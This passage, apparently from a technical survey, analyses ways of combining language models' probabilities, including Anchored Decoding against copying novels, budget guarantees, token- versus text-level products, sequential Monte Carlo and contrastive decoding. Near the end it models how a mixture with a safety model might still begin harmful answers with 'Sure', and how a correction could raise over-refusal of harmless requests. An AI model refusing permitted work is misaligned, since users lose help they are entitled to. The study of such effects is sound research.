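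The models continued excerpts from 16 copyrighted novels. The researchers compared the continuations with the originals using six measures of copying: two of overlapping words, two of the longest exact match (in words and in characters), one of the total length of copied passages, and one of shared three-word phrases. For each measure, they calculated how much of the gap between the base model and the safety model each method closed, then averaged the six results. They measured factuality as the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. GPT-4.1-mini graded the fluency of the novel continuations from 1 to 5.

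The table gives each method's best results with TinyComma and Llama 3.1 70B among settings that closed at least 75% of the copying gap. It also includes Llama alone for comparison.

| Method | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| TinyComma alone | 0.09 | 3.0 |
| CP-Fuse | 0.20 | 3.21 |
| MemFree | 0.37 | 3.18 |
| RCAD | 0.37 | 3.38 |
| TokenSwap | 0.44 | 3.77 |
| Anchored Decoding | 0.53 | 4.02 |
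| Llama 3.1 70B alone | 0.52 | 4.04 |

RCAD retrieves a protected passage and divides out its influence on the base model. TokenSwap takes the probabilities of common words such as "the" from the small model and the rest from the large one. CP-Fuse does badly here partly because it gives a weak 1.8-billion-parameter model as much influence as a 70-billion-parameter one, which Abad and colleagues did not design it to do.

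Anchored Decoding reached 0.53 and 4.02 at *k* = 5, a budget of 1,000 nats over 200 tokens. The full results show how these values change with the budget.

| *k* | Total budget *K*, in nats | Copying gap closed | Longest match, in words | Factuality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 | over 99% | 1.7 | 0.24 | 3.52 |
| 1.5 | 300 | over 99% | 1.7 | 0.48 | 3.86 |
| 3 | 600 | 94% | 2.2 | 0.53 | 4.01 |
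| 5 | 1,000 | 80% | 3.5 | 0.53 | 4.02 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 55% | 5.8 | 0.54 | 4.02 |
| 20 | 4,000 | 3% | 10.6 | 0.54 | 4.05 |

Setting *k* = 3 is a better choice than the setting with the best headline scores, because the text was almost as good and the program copied much less. It also allows a fairer comparison with TokenSwap, which closed 93% of the gap but scored lower on both factuality and fluency.

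Biographies of the Korean singer IU became more accurate as the budget *k* increased. TinyComma alone described IU as an American man in the Black Eyed Peas. At *k* = 0.5, the mixture correctly described IU as a woman but said she was born in Los Angeles, and at *k* = 1 it correctly described her as a South Korean singer. Facts about little-known people took a larger budget to recover because the safety model has rarely learned them, and the program treats them like memorized passages, since both appear as tokens to which only the base model assigns high probability.

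For all six pairs, Anchored Decoding had the best factuality and fluency among the methods that closed 75% of the gap. Llama 3.1 70B is the hardest test, since its longest match averaged 10.7 words, compared with 3.0 for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama 4 Scout. The safety models averaged about 1.5 words, so there was little copying to prevent with Qwen and Llama 4 Scout.

He and colleagues also removed parts of the method one at a time. Each change gave a worse balance between copying and quality:

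- using the base model alone when it fits the budget and the safety model alone when it doesn't, with no mixture in between
- dropping the prefix debt, or averaging it over the whole prompt
- giving every token the same budget, with no saving
- making the whole budget available from the start.

Mixing took about 1.1 times as long per token as running Llama 3.1 70B alone, because TinyComma adds only 2.6% to the computation. Byte-level mixing took 1.5 times as long, and the first byte took 3.6 seconds to arrive, compared with 0.14 seconds for Llama alone. Most of that wait came from calculating the debt, and without that step it fell to 0.19 seconds.

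### What the budget guarantees

How well a budget protects against copying depends on the kind of distance it limits. Let *b* be the safety model's probability of a bad output and *a* the mixture's. Sorting all outputs into "bad" and "not bad" cannot increase the KL divergence, so a budget of *K* implies

$$a\ln\frac{a}{b} + (1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b} \;\le\; K$$

The left side is at least *a* ln(1/*b*) − ln 2, which gives

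$$a \;\le\; \frac{K+\ln 2}{\ln(1/b)}$$

Suppose the safety model writes a passage with probability *e*^−150. With a budget of 20 nats, the mixture could still write it up to about 14% of the time. The bound is this weak because KL divergence is an average, so it can stay low even if a model sometimes recites a passage, as we saw in the last section.

A worst-case budget of the same size, like the stricter version of near access-freeness, would limit the chance to *e*^20 × *e*^−150 = *e*^−130. He and colleagues derive a worst-case version of their method, which caps each token's probability at *e*^(*k_t*) times the safety model's and multiplies the base model's remaining probabilities by a constant so that the total is one. Its text was more fluent for a given amount of copying but less factual. They prefer to limit the average because courts usually ask whether two works are similar overall,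 which in their view makes a limit on every token too strict.

*What Does a Copyright Budget Certify?* (Vijayavallabh, 2026) proves that neither kind of budget guarantees anything once *K* reaches ln(1/*b*), because the budget is then large enough for the mixture to write the passage every time. Vijayavallabh measured ln(1/*b*) under TinyComma for 758 protected passages of 64 tokens each and found a median of 205 nats. At *k* = 3, the total budget of 600 nats exceeded ln(1/*b*) for every passage. The headline scores used an even larger budget of 1,000 nats.

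Smaller budgets do give a guarantee, but a weak one. At *k* = 0.5, the total budget is 100 nats, which limits the chance of reproducing a typical 50-token passage to 63%. In Vijayavallabh's main comparison, which used Llama 3.1 8B, a language model judged the text at this setting no better than TinyComma's.

The theorem gives a tighter bound for the beginning of an answer, because the first 64 tokens can contribute at most 64*k* nats. The chance that an answer opens with the median passage is then at most 94% at *k* = 3 and 47% at *k* = 1.5. At *k* = 5 the theorem still gives no limit.

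The safety claim for Anchored Decoding therefore rests on its measured behaviour. One of the removal experiments supports this reading, because a version that could use the whole budget from the start gave a worse balance between copying and quality, even though it had the same total budget and so the same guarantee for the whole text.

The difference probably arises because reciting a passage requires a large divergence from the safety model at almost every token. If the safety model gives the next word of a passage a probability of 0.01, making that word certain takes 4.6 nats. A limit of 1.5 nats lets the mixture raise the probability only to about 47%, so a long recitation soon breaks off. TinyComma's figure of 205 nats for 64 tokens averages 3.2 nats per token, and He and colleagues found that copying increased noticeably around *k* = 3. Vijayavallabh saw the same pattern in nine pairs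 of models, where near-verbatim copying began when *k* was between 0.88 and 1.17 times the average number of nats per token needed to recite the passage.

This explanation is not a guarantee. A program that saves unused budget could use it to recite a passage later in the text, and a passage made of common phrases would use less of it than average. The evidence also covers only prompts like those tested.

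Lowering the total budget far enough for a strong guarantee would remove most of the benefit of the base model. On ordinary prompts, Vijayavallabh's mixtures used about 0.86 nats per token when the base model could write freely, or 171 nats for 200 tokens. Reproducing a typical protected passage of 50 tokens takes only 160 nats, so a single limit on the whole text cannot both let the base model write normally and rule out such a passage.

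Vijayavallabh proposes a method with a much smaller budget. The safety model writes *n* complete answers, and another model picks one. Each answer's probability can rise to at most *n* times its original value, so the worst-case distance is at most log *n*, however long the text is. With 64 answers, the budget is 4.2 nats, and the chance of reproducing the typical 50-token passage, given the text before it, is at most about 10⁻⁶⁸.

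The drawback is that this method doesn't use the base model, so its answers can contain only information from the safety model. On the trivia test TriviaQA, it answered 19% of questions correctly. Anchored Decoding answered 62%, but only at *k* = 20, where it simply runs the base model. Writing 64 answers on a server running only the safety model also took about 22 times as much computing time as Anchored Decoding. If the safety model's training data contains protected text, choosing among many answers can make copying more likely. In tests with safety models deliberately trained on such text, choosing among 64 answers made copying up to seven times as frequent.

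### Uses other than copyright

He and colleagues suggest using the method wherever a trusted model should limit a more capable one, for example to protect private information, enforce safety policies, prevent insecure code or stop image generators from copying. Their additional experiments cover only text and copyright. The method also worked on New York Times articles, with an instruction-tuned version of Llama, and on stories that might borrow characters from a novel without copying its words. At *k* = 1.5, Llama 3.1 70B kept nearly all of its programming ability, solving 49% of a set of problems compared with 51% without the limit. The test did not check whether the code was secure.

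Harmful requests would be a harder case. A long protected passage may have a probability of *e*^−150 or less under the safety model, but a safety model might comply with a harmful request 0.1% of the time, a probability of *e*^−6.9. A budget of 7 nats for the whole answer would not limit how often the mixture complies. Guaranteeing a compliance rate of at most 1% would require a budget of about 0.014 nats, which would leave the base model almost no influence.

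## Why does multiplying token by token differ from multiplying whole texts, and what does it cost to correct?

Nearly all the methods described so far multiply the models' probabilities at each token and rescale the results to sum to one. But several results they rely on, including the realignment formula and the near access-freeness guarantee, apply to products of the models' probabilities for whole texts. The two products can differ because models that assign similar probabilities to the next token may still assign different probabilities to what follows it.

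### A two-token example

Suppose every text has two tokens. Two models each start with "a" or "b" with equal probability. After "a", both give "c" and "d" equal probability. After "b", the first model gives "c" probability 0.9 and "d" 0.1, while the second gives "c" 0.1 and "d" 0.9. The table shows the result of combining the two models with equal weights.

| Text | Model 1 | Model 2 | Square root of the product | Token-level product | Text-level product |
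|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a c | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| a d | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.3125 |
| b c | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| b d | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.1875 |

The token-level product starts with "b" 50% of the time, because the models agree completely about the first token. The tokens "c" and "d" each get √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3 after "b", and the program rescales both to 0.5, which removes the evidence that the models disagree. The text-level product rescales only once, at the end, and starts with "b" 37.5% of the time, because neither text that begins with "b" is likely under both models.

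### How the normalizers accumulate

Both products start from the same quantity, the product of the models' probabilities for a whole text *y*, each raised to its weight. The token-level product divides it by the normalizers *Z*₁, *Z*₂, ..., *Z_N* that arise along the text, and the text-level product divides it by a single number, *Z*_text. Therefore

$$\frac{P_{\text{text}}(y)}{P_{\text{token}}(y)} = \frac{Z_1 Z_2\cdots Z_N}{Z_{\text{text}}}$$

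In the example, the normalizers multiply to 1 for texts that begin with "a" and to 0.6 for texts that begin with "b". If they multiplied to the same number for every text, multiplying token by token would give the same distribution as multiplying whole texts.

Small disagreements compound over a long text. Suppose two equally weighted models choose between two tokens, and one gives the first token 50% while the other gives it 80%. The normalizer is then about 0.95. If this happens at each of 100 tokens, the normalizers multiply to about 0.0059. Relative to a text on which the models agree throughout, this text is therefore about 169 times as likely under the token-level product as under the text-level product.

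This also weakens any bound proved for whole texts. Suppose the safety model has a one-in-a-million chance of writing a text from some bad set, and the base model has a one-in-a-hundred chance. Hölder's inequality then limits the set's total weight under the equal-weight product, before normalization, to one in 10,000. If the normalizer is 0.95 at each of 100 tokens along every bad text, the limit for the token-level product is 169 times higher, or 1.7%.

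The memorized passage from the section on guarantees is a more extreme case. The token-level product writes three memorized words in a row 44% of the time. If the models agree completely once the text leaves the passage, the text-level product writes them only about 0.1% of the time, roughly as rarely as CP-Fuse.

With a negative weight, the correction can go in the opposite direction. If the first model in the two-token example has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of −1, the normalizer after "b" is 8.1. The token-level product still starts with "b" half the time, but the text-level product does so 89% of the time. If the first model is a tuned version of the second, "b c" is the text with the highest reward, and training with half the penalty would teach the model to start with "b" to produce that text. The token-level product cannot adjust the first token for what follows, which is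 why realignment and proxy-tuning are only approximations.

### Why the correct next token is hard to compute

Any valid distribution over texts can be written as a series of next-token probabilities, as Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, point out. For the text-level product, with *s* for the text so far, they are

$$P(t\mid s)\;\propto\; F(s,t)\prod_k p_k(t\mid s)^{w_k},\qquad F(s,t)=\sum_{y}\prod_k p_k(y\mid s,t)^{w_k}$$

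The sum runs over every possible continuation *y*. With equal weights, the factor *F* measures how much the models will agree later. The token-level product leaves *F* out. In the example, *F* is 1 after "a" and 0.6 after "b". With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰⁰ continuations of 100 tokens, so no computer could add them up one by one.

In *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*, Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) studied the same problem with a yes-or-no filter in place of a second model. The ideal distribution keeps only the base model's texts that pass the filter, in their original proportions. If the filter forbids the word "malaria", a program that merely blocks the word will still write "This proliferation of mosquitoes raises the risk of" and then have to finish the sentence some other way. The ideal distribution makes that opening less likely.

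For n-gram models the ideal distribution is easy to compute, because the next word depends only on the last few words, so the program can reuse its sums. A neural model's prediction may depend on the entire text, so the program can't reuse sums this way.

Kim and colleagues also proved that no general shortcut exists if P ≠ NP, the widely believed but unproved conjecture that some problems are hard to solve even though their solutions are easy to check. Their proof, adapted from a 2020 result by Lin and colleagues, uses a base model that writes a logic problem followed by a random attempt at a solution, and a filter that checks the attempt. The ideal distribution then contains only solvable problems. If a fast model could produce that distribution token by token, you could tell from the probability it gave a problem whether the problem has a solution.

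The theorem covers one model and a filter, but a similar construction works for two models. Both models write a random problem and a random attempt at solving it. The first then always writes "correct", while the second checks the attempt and writes "correct" or "wrong". Their text-level product gives probability only to texts with correct solutions, so computing its next-token probabilities would again require deciding which problems are solvable. These are worst cases, and the theorem does not rule out good approximations on ordinary text.

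A related problem had already come up in programs that label the words of a sentence one at a time. *Globally Normalized Transition-Based Neural Networks* (Andor et al., 2016) describes a word that needs label B if the next word is "c" and label D if it is "e". A program that normalizes at each word, before seeing the next one, must divide its probability between B and D, so its probabilities of labelling the two sentences correctly can add up to at most 1. A program that normalizes over whole sequences of labels can come close to 1 on both, because a wrong label leads to a low score later, and that score is not rescaled at each word.

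Andor and colleagues approximated the whole-sequence normalizer by summing over the best candidates found so far. Using it instead of normalizing at each step raised average accuracy in labelling parts of speech only from 97.30% to 97.47%. The difference was larger for parsing. When the parser couldn't look ahead in the sentence, accuracy fell by more than 10 percentage points with per-step normalization but hardly changed with the whole-sequence version.

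### Sampling whole texts

When the weights are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, a simple procedure samples exactly from the text-level product. It samples each token from the token-level product, but at each step it continues only with a probability equal to the normalizer. Otherwise it discards the text and starts again. In the two-token example, it keeps every text that begins with "a" and 60% of those that begin with "b", which gives the correct 37.5%.

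This takes too long when the models disagree often. If every normalizer were 0.95, one attempt in 169 would reach 100 tokens. Most attempts would end early, but the program would still generate about 3,400 tokens for each 100-token text it completed. The procedure also fails with negative weights, because they can make a normalizer exceed 1, and it then can't be used as a probability.

Importance sampling instead keeps every draw. The program writes several texts with the token-level product, weights each one by the product of its normalizers, and picks one with probability proportional to its weight. The average weight is also an unbiased estimate of *Z*_text. In the two-token example, drawing two texts lowers the chance of starting with "b" from 50% to 43.8%, and drawing ten lowers it to 38.7%. The number of draws needed for a good approximation grows exponentially with the divergence of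 the text-level product from the token-level one. A divergence of 10 nats requires roughly 22,000 draws.

Sequential Monte Carlo makes better use of the draws by comparing texts while they are still unfinished. Chan and colleagues start with *M* empty texts, called particles, each with a weight of 1.

1. Extend: the program draws the next token of each particle from the token-level product.
2. Weight: it multiplies each particle's weight by the normalizer of that step.
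3. Resample: if the weights have become too uneven, it draws *M* particles from the current ones, with replacement and in proportion to their weights, and then gives them all the same weight.

The program repeats these steps until every particle is finished. Resampling copies the promising texts and drops the others, so the program spends less time on texts the models disagree about. To decide when to resample, it computes an effective number of particles, the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of their squares. If one of ten particles has ten times the weight of each of the others, the effective number is 3.3. Chan and colleagues resample when the effective number falls below 90% of *M*.

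The method gives the exact text-level product only as the number of particles grows without limit. With few particles, resampling can leave near-copies of a single text, and it may drop a particle early that would have turned out well. *Cache Coherent Resampling for Efficient Test Time Scaling in LLM Reasoning* applied a version of the method to mathematics problems and found that this loss of variety strongly predicts failure. That version solved 80.6% of the MATH500 problems, but the slowest 5% took more than 73.7 seconds each.

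Better estimates of *F* would help the program evaluate unfinished texts. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* trains functions to predict how well a partial text will turn out, much as Yang and Klein's classifier predicts an attribute. But even with perfect predictions, the program would still need many particles. In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues analysed how accurate these methods are and how much computation they need. According to slides on their work from Stanford (2026), the number of particles the ordinary algorithm needs may grow at least with the square root of the text's length, so a text four times as long could need twice as many. They propose adding a rejection step to avoid this.

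### Physicists, authors and three practical tasks

Chan and colleagues first tested how much the two products differ, using GPT-2 and the prompts from the first section, "My favorite physicist is" and "My favorite author is". They searched for 200 likely completions of the token-level product and scored each one under both products. Compared with the token-level product, the text-level product gave relatively more probability to "Carl Sagan" and less to "a great guy". Both prompts make "a" a likely next word, and the token-level product does not lower its probability to account for what each prompt makes likely after it.

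They then compared both sets of scores with GPT-2's probabilities for the same completions after "My favorite physicist and author is". The correlation was 0.958 for the text-level product and 0.090 for the token-level one, and the latter is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For this pair of prompts, only the text-level product matched what a user would expect. The test used one small model and a list of completions selected using the token-level product, so it does not show how often such a large gap occurs.

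The main experiments used three tasks with answers a program can check: writing data in a required format (JSON), sorting words alphabetically, and turning questions into database queries (SQL). For each task, Chan and colleagues took 100 problems and combined two prompts for the same model, with equal weights and ten particles. The models were Qwen2.5 7B, Phi-4 14B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each kind of combination, the table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of the best of four rules: the product, the minimum, the plain average and the maximum.

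| Task | Model | Better prompt alone | Best token-level rule | Best text-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON | Qwen | 95.6 | 96.4 | 96.0 |
| JSON | Phi | 83.5 | 87.2 | 87.4 |
| JSON | Llama | 86.3 | 88.6 | 88.9 |
| Sorting | Qwen | 13.9 | 15.0 | 15.3 |
| Sorting | Phi | 27.7 | 27.2 | 28.2 |
| Sorting | Llama | 38.6 | 45.0 | 42.3 |
| SQL | Qwen | 53.6 | 52.6 | 51.2 |
| SQL | Llama | 38.4 | 43.6 | 41.9 |

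Combining prompts usually helped, by up to 3.9 points with the text-level rules. It helped most on problems where both prompts had moderate success, since a prompt that always fails contributes nothing. On SQL, Qwen did much better with the second prompt than with the first (53.6% against 40.0%), and no combination matched the second prompt alone.

The correction made little difference. The text-level rule scored higher than the token-level rule in four of the eight rows, by at most one point, and lower in the other four, by up to 2.7 points. For the product alone, the correction changed Phi's sorting score from 27.2% to 27.6% and Llama's from 43.2% to 40.9%. The token-level scores often have margins of error of 3 to 5 points, which could hide small effects in either direction. Using 25 particles instead of ten changed no text-level result by more than 0.4 points.

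Chan and colleagues also compared runs on the same problem and found that, for the product, runs closer to the text-level distribution tended to be more accurate. The average correlation ranged from 0.03 to 0.31 across the nine combinations of task and model, and six of the nine were statistically significant. They found no such benefit for the plain average. Theory predicts none, because an equal average of whole-text distributions is correct exactly as often as its members are on average. A perfect correction would only bring the token-by-token average down to that level.

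They also combined different models by working byte by byte. Qwen and Llama together solved 55.5% of the SQL problems, slightly more than the best single model's 53.6%. Phi and Llama together sorted 41.1% of the word lists correctly, compared with 38.6% for Llama alone. On JSON, the best pair scored 92.6%, below the 95.6% Qwen scored alone.

The text-level product is defined over whole texts, so in principle it hardly depends on whether a program works with bytes or tokens. This would remove the problem from the first section, where the result depended on how finely the outcomes were divided. But Llama's best sorting score fell from 42.3% with tokens to 34.0% with bytes. Both versions target nearly the same distribution, so ten particles were probably too few for at least one of them.

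The table below gives the average time in seconds for one JSON problem.

| Model | Model alone | Token-level combination | Text-level, 10 particles | Text-level, 25 particles | Text-level by bytes, 10 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.76 | 2.34 | 15.24 | 32.88 | 63.45 |
| Phi-4 14B | 1.42 | 3.84 | 23.27 | 59.90 | 166.76 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.79 | 2.96 | 18.89 | 45.64 | 47.52 |

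With ten particles, the correction took six to seven times as long as the token-level combination and 16 to 24 times as long as the model alone. Working byte by byte took 60 to 117 times as long as the model alone. Better software could reduce these times by running the particles in parallel. But a developer could use the same computing time to generate several token-level answers and pick the best, an alternative that Chan and colleagues did not test.

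### When the correction is worth paying for

The results do not justify the extra time for ordinary use on tasks like these. The correction matters more when the models' predictions are similar at first and diverge later, or when a developer needs a guarantee that holds only for whole texts. The memorized passage is an example of both.

A developer can check for the problem cheaply, because the token-level program already computes every normalizer. It only has to add up their logarithms for each text. The divergence of the token-level product from the text-level one is

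$$\mathrm{KL}(P_{\text{token}}\,\|\,P_{\text{text}}) = \log \mathbb{E}[Z_1\cdots Z_N] - \mathbb{E}[\log (Z_1\cdots Z_N)]$$

where both averages are over texts written by the token-level product. In the two-token example, this comes to only 0.03 nats. If the sums of logarithms are similar across many sampled texts, the correction would probably change little, though a sample can miss rare texts with extreme values.

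Chan and colleagues also tested mathematics and multiple-choice questions, and report benefits for mathematics but not for the multiple-choice test MMLU. None of their experiments measured toxicity or harmful compliance, so it remains an open question whether the correction makes a mixture with a safety model safer.

The effect of the correction depends on how much the models disagree later in the text. In the three-token example, the mixture opens with "Sure" 3.1% of the time. Suppose the models agree on how to continue a refusal but disagree on how to continue a harmful answer, with a normalizer of 0.9 at each of the next 20 tokens. The text-level product would then lower the chance of "Sure" to about 0.4%. If the safety model instead stops giving harmful continuations low probability once an answer has begun with "Sure", the models no longer disagree and the correction does nothing.

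The same mechanism could increase over-refusal, because refusals are short and use stock phrases, while helpful answers are long and can be worded in many ways. Suppose a refusal takes 10 tokens and an answer takes 200, and differences in how the two models word the answer give a normalizer of 0.98 at each of the 190 extra tokens. The correction would then multiply the odds of refusing by about 46, even if both models were equally likely to refuse. Safety tests of the correction should therefore include harmless requests.

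### The cost of running several models

Even without the correction, every model in a product has to process every token. Computation grows roughly with the number of parameters, so adding two 7-billion-parameter models to a 70-billion-parameter one takes about 20% more computation. Memory grows in the same proportion. At two bytes per parameter, the large model takes 140 gigabytes and the small pair 28, and each model also stores its own record of the text so far. Two prompts to the same model can share one copy of its weights, but the model still has to process both. These estimates leave out the time spent moving and combining probabilities. That overhead may explain why Chan and colleagues' token-level combinations took about three times as long as one model, even though they processed only two prompts.

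Speculative decoding, the drafting technique that several methods in earlier sections used, reduces the waiting time. Suppose the drafts come from a fast model with distribution *q*. To sample from a target distribution *p*, the program accepts a drafted token *t* with probability min(1, *p*(*t*)/*q*(*t*)). At the first rejection, it discards the rest of the draft and draws a replacement in proportion to *p* − *q*, among the tokens for which this is positive. The output follows *p* exactly. A drafted token passes with probability

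$$\sum_t \min\{p(t),\,q(t)\}$$

so drafting works best when *q* is close to *p*. The target can be a geometric mixture. In the three-token example, the program would accept 97% of the safety model's drafts but only 53% of the base model's.

For single models, *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (2025) reports that speculation usually cuts waiting time by a factor of two to three, and by more than three when a server adapts draft length to its traffic. *Fast Large Language Model Collaborative Decoding via Speculation* (2025) applies speculation to any combination of two models and proves that the output still follows the combined distribution. It also proves that, for weighted ensembles, speculation can always be at least as fast as running both models at every token.

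If an average gives the drafting model a weight of 0.3, each token's probability in the average is at least 0.3 times its probability under that model, so the program accepts at least 30% of the model's drafts. A product has no such minimum, because when two models each give very low probability to the other's most likely tokens, their product can favour a token that neither would often draft.

When the models diverge, speculative decoding discards most of each draft. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (Emara, Barba da Costa and colleagues) instead keeps the drafted tokens, weights them, and resamples among several drafts. Ordinary speculative decoding doesn't change the token-level product, so that product still differs from the text-level product.

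Distillation trains one model to imitate the product, which avoids running several models to generate text. The 2026 experiments with small expert pairs, described in the section on capability, did this with token-level products. Kim and colleagues instead trained a model to approximate the ideal filtered distribution over whole texts, then sampled from it until a text passed the filter. Their theorem rules out a perfect imitation in general, so the final check is necessary to guarantee that every returned text passes.

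If *g* is the ideal distribution, *a*′ the trained model and *g*′ the output after filtering, then

$$\mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,a') = \mathrm{KL}(g\,\|\,g') - \log(\text{share of texts accepted})$$

Neither term on the right can be negative, so training *a*′ to be closer to *g* limits both the error in the output and the number of rejected texts.

In one test, Gemma 2B had to write 30 tokens containing the word "amazing". The untrained model succeeded about once in 435 attempts. After training on 800,000 samples, it succeeded about once in 2.4 attempts (41.6%), and the accepted texts stayed close to the ideal distribution. In samples alone, the training saves more than it uses after about 1,850 accepted texts. Asking for the word in a prompt also raised the success rate, but the texts were more alike and usually put "amazing" near the beginning. In a second test, GPT-2 had to give sad stories a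 happy ending, and training raised its success rate from 0.5% to 30.6%.

Kim and colleagues suggest using the method against jailbreaks but did not test this. The method can only be as reliable as its filter. Distillation also fixes the mixing weights, so a developer who wants a different balance between safety and usefulness must retrain the model.

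## When does multiplying distributions make the output worse?

Earlier sections described failures that build up over a text, such as refusals followed by harmful content and errors from multiplying token by token. Multiplying can also produce a bad distribution for a single token, most often when one of the weights is negative.

### Division by small numbers

Suppose a nonsense token has a probability of 10⁻⁵ under both the base model and the expert, and 10⁻⁸ under the anti-expert. DExperts at α = 2 multiplies the base probability by the square of the expert-to-anti-expert ratio, or 1,000², which gives the token a weight of 10. If the expert and anti-expert probabilities are about equal for every other token, those tokens have a total weight of about 1. DExperts then picks the nonsense token about 91% of the time, even though all three models give it a very low probability. The gap between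 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁸ may be an accident of training.

DExperts' truncation prevents this by discarding unlikely tokens first. Contrastive decoding needs a similar safeguard. *Contrastive Decoding* (Li, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) built the method from two ordinary models of different sizes. It looks for text with the highest ratio of the large model's probability to the small model's. The small model is the anti-expert and needs no special training. Small models repeat themselves and drift off topic more often than large ones, so dividing by their probabilities should penalize those faults.

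Ranking tokens only by the ratio of their probability under the large model to that under the small one can put absurd tokens first. In a sentence that should have continued with "1961", the token "NetMessage" had a probability of 3 × 10⁻⁹ under the large model and 8 × 10⁻¹⁴ under the small one, and its ratio of about 37,500 was the highest of all. The ratio also ranks obvious tokens too low. After "unic", both models give "orn" a probability of about 0.99, so its ratio is almost exactly 1, lower than that of many bad continuations.

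Li and colleagues therefore added a plausibility constraint. The program considers only tokens that have at least a tenth of the probability of the large model's favourite:

$$p_{\text{large}}(t) \;\ge\; 0.1\,\max_s\, p_{\text{large}}(s)$$

This removes "NetMessage" and leaves "orn" as the only candidate after "unic". Whenever the large model gives one token more than 91% probability, no other token can reach a tenth of that, so the small model has no influence.

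Without the constraint, perplexity rose from 18 to about 200,000 for GPT-2 XL. The MAUVE score, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.92 to 0.01. When the constraint was applied, human raters preferred contrastive decoding for coherence 2.6 times as often as ordinary sampling from the most likely tokens. Text from contrastive decoding was somewhat more repetitive than sampled text, especially in stories.

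The constraint does not catch every bad token. *Explaining and Improving Contrastive Decoding* (Chang, Peng et al., 2024) describes a question about flying animals whose obvious answer is "bees". Both models give "bees" a high probability, but only the large one also gives a fair probability to "invertebrates", a worse answer because many invertebrates cannot fly. Suppose the large model gives "bees" 0.60 and "invertebrates" 0.15, while the small one gives them 0.60 and 0.005. Both answers pass the constraint. With a weight of 2 on the large model and −1 on the small one, "bees" gets 0.6 before rescaling and "invertebrates" gets 4.5. The product ranks the worse answer higher because the small model gives it a much lower probability than "bees".

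A stricter threshold would remove "invertebrates", but it would also remove many good tokens and make the text less varied. Chang and colleagues instead use models of intermediate sizes to estimate how each token's probability changes with model size, then retrain the small model so that the combination follows that trend. On the tests LAMBADA and CommonsenseQA, this let a model with 6.9 billion parameters predict the answers about as well as or better than one with 12 billion.

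### Too much strength

O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave the method an adjustable strength, β:

$$p(t)\;\propto\;p_{\text{large}}(t)\left(\frac{p_{\text{large}}(t)}{p_{\text{small}}(t)}\right)^{\beta}$$

They combined four LLaMA models with a small 1.5-billion-parameter model and kept the plausibility constraint. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K math problems solved at each strength.

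| Strength β | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B | LLaMA 30B | LLaMA 65B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contrast) | 10.7 | 17.0 | 35.2 | 51.0 |
| 0.25 | 11.5 | 21.0 | 40.0 | 57.7 |
| 0.5 | 13.6 | 22.9 | 43.4 | 56.8 |
| 1 | 11.0 | 20.4 | 42.0 | 44.6 |

A moderate strength helped every model. At β = 1, the largest model did worse than with no contrast at all.

A theorem by Chang and colleagues suggests why. If every token's logit changed in a straight line with the logarithm of model size, contrastive decoding would give exactly the logits of a larger, hypothetical model, with size

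$$s_{\text{large}}\left(\frac{s_{\text{large}}}{s_{\text{small}}}\right)^{\beta}$$

For the 65B model, this is about 170 billion parameters at β = 0.25, 430 billion at β = 0.5 and 2.8 trillion at β = 1. A straight line through only two models is unlikely to stay accurate at more than 40 times the size of the larger one.

The best strength also depends on the task. At β = 1, the 65B model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, rose from 84.2% to 88.0%, while its score on the easy questions of a science test fell from 79.1% to 76.9%.

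Methods with no second model have the same problem. An and colleagues add a fixed bonus to the logits of words typical of a chosen reading level. A bonus of 1.5 multiplies a word's odds against words without the bonus by about 4.5. The output matched the requested level 65% of the time with a bonus of 1.0 and 85% with 1.5, but larger bonuses lowered the match rate and made the text less fluent and coherent. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar rise and fall when they subtracted a harmful prompt, and they suggest that a large weight also suppresses good tokens.

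### Unreliable guidance

A product gives more influence to the more confident model, whether or not that model is right. Suppose a base model assigns 90% probability to the correct answer and 10% to a wrong one, while a small expert assigns them 1% and 99%. The equal-weight product assigns the correct answer 23%, compared with 46% for a plain average.

*To Intervene or Not* (Gan, Li and Luo, 2026) studied how often a small model's guidance helps, testing pairs drawn from nine models on six benchmarks. It used a method called NUDGING, in which a small tuned model chooses the next token whenever an untuned base model gives its most likely token a probability below 40%. NUDGING replaces tokens instead of multiplying distributions, but it relies on the small model's predictions in much the same way.

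The choice of guide mattered. On 100 GSM8K problems, Llama 3.1 8B solved 11% alone, 59% when guided by a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model, and 27% when guided by a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Pairs in which the small model wrote more than about 20% of the tokens generally did worse, and the correlation was statistically significant on three of the six benchmarks. Gan and colleagues think the small model often struggles at the same points as the base model, and that a bad token then makes the text harder to continue, which leads to more interventions.

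Limiting the small model to 15% of the tokens did not help. When Qwen guided Gemma, the limit lowered the GSM8K score from 54% to 46%. This suggests that frequent intervention is mostly a symptom of poor guidance, since the limit discards good suggestions along with bad ones.

Gan and colleagues propose setting the weight by confidence instead. Write *m*_small and *m*_base for the highest probability that each model gives to any token, and *t** for the small model's favourite token. Whenever the base model is unsure, their method, BlendIn, gives the small model a weight of

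$$w = \frac{m_{\text{small}}}{m_{\text{small}}+m_{\text{base}}} + 0.1\,p_{\text{base}}(t^*)$$

with a maximum of 1. The second term adds a little weight if the base model also considers the suggestion plausible. BlendIn then takes a weighted average of the two distributions, though the same rule could set the weights in a product.

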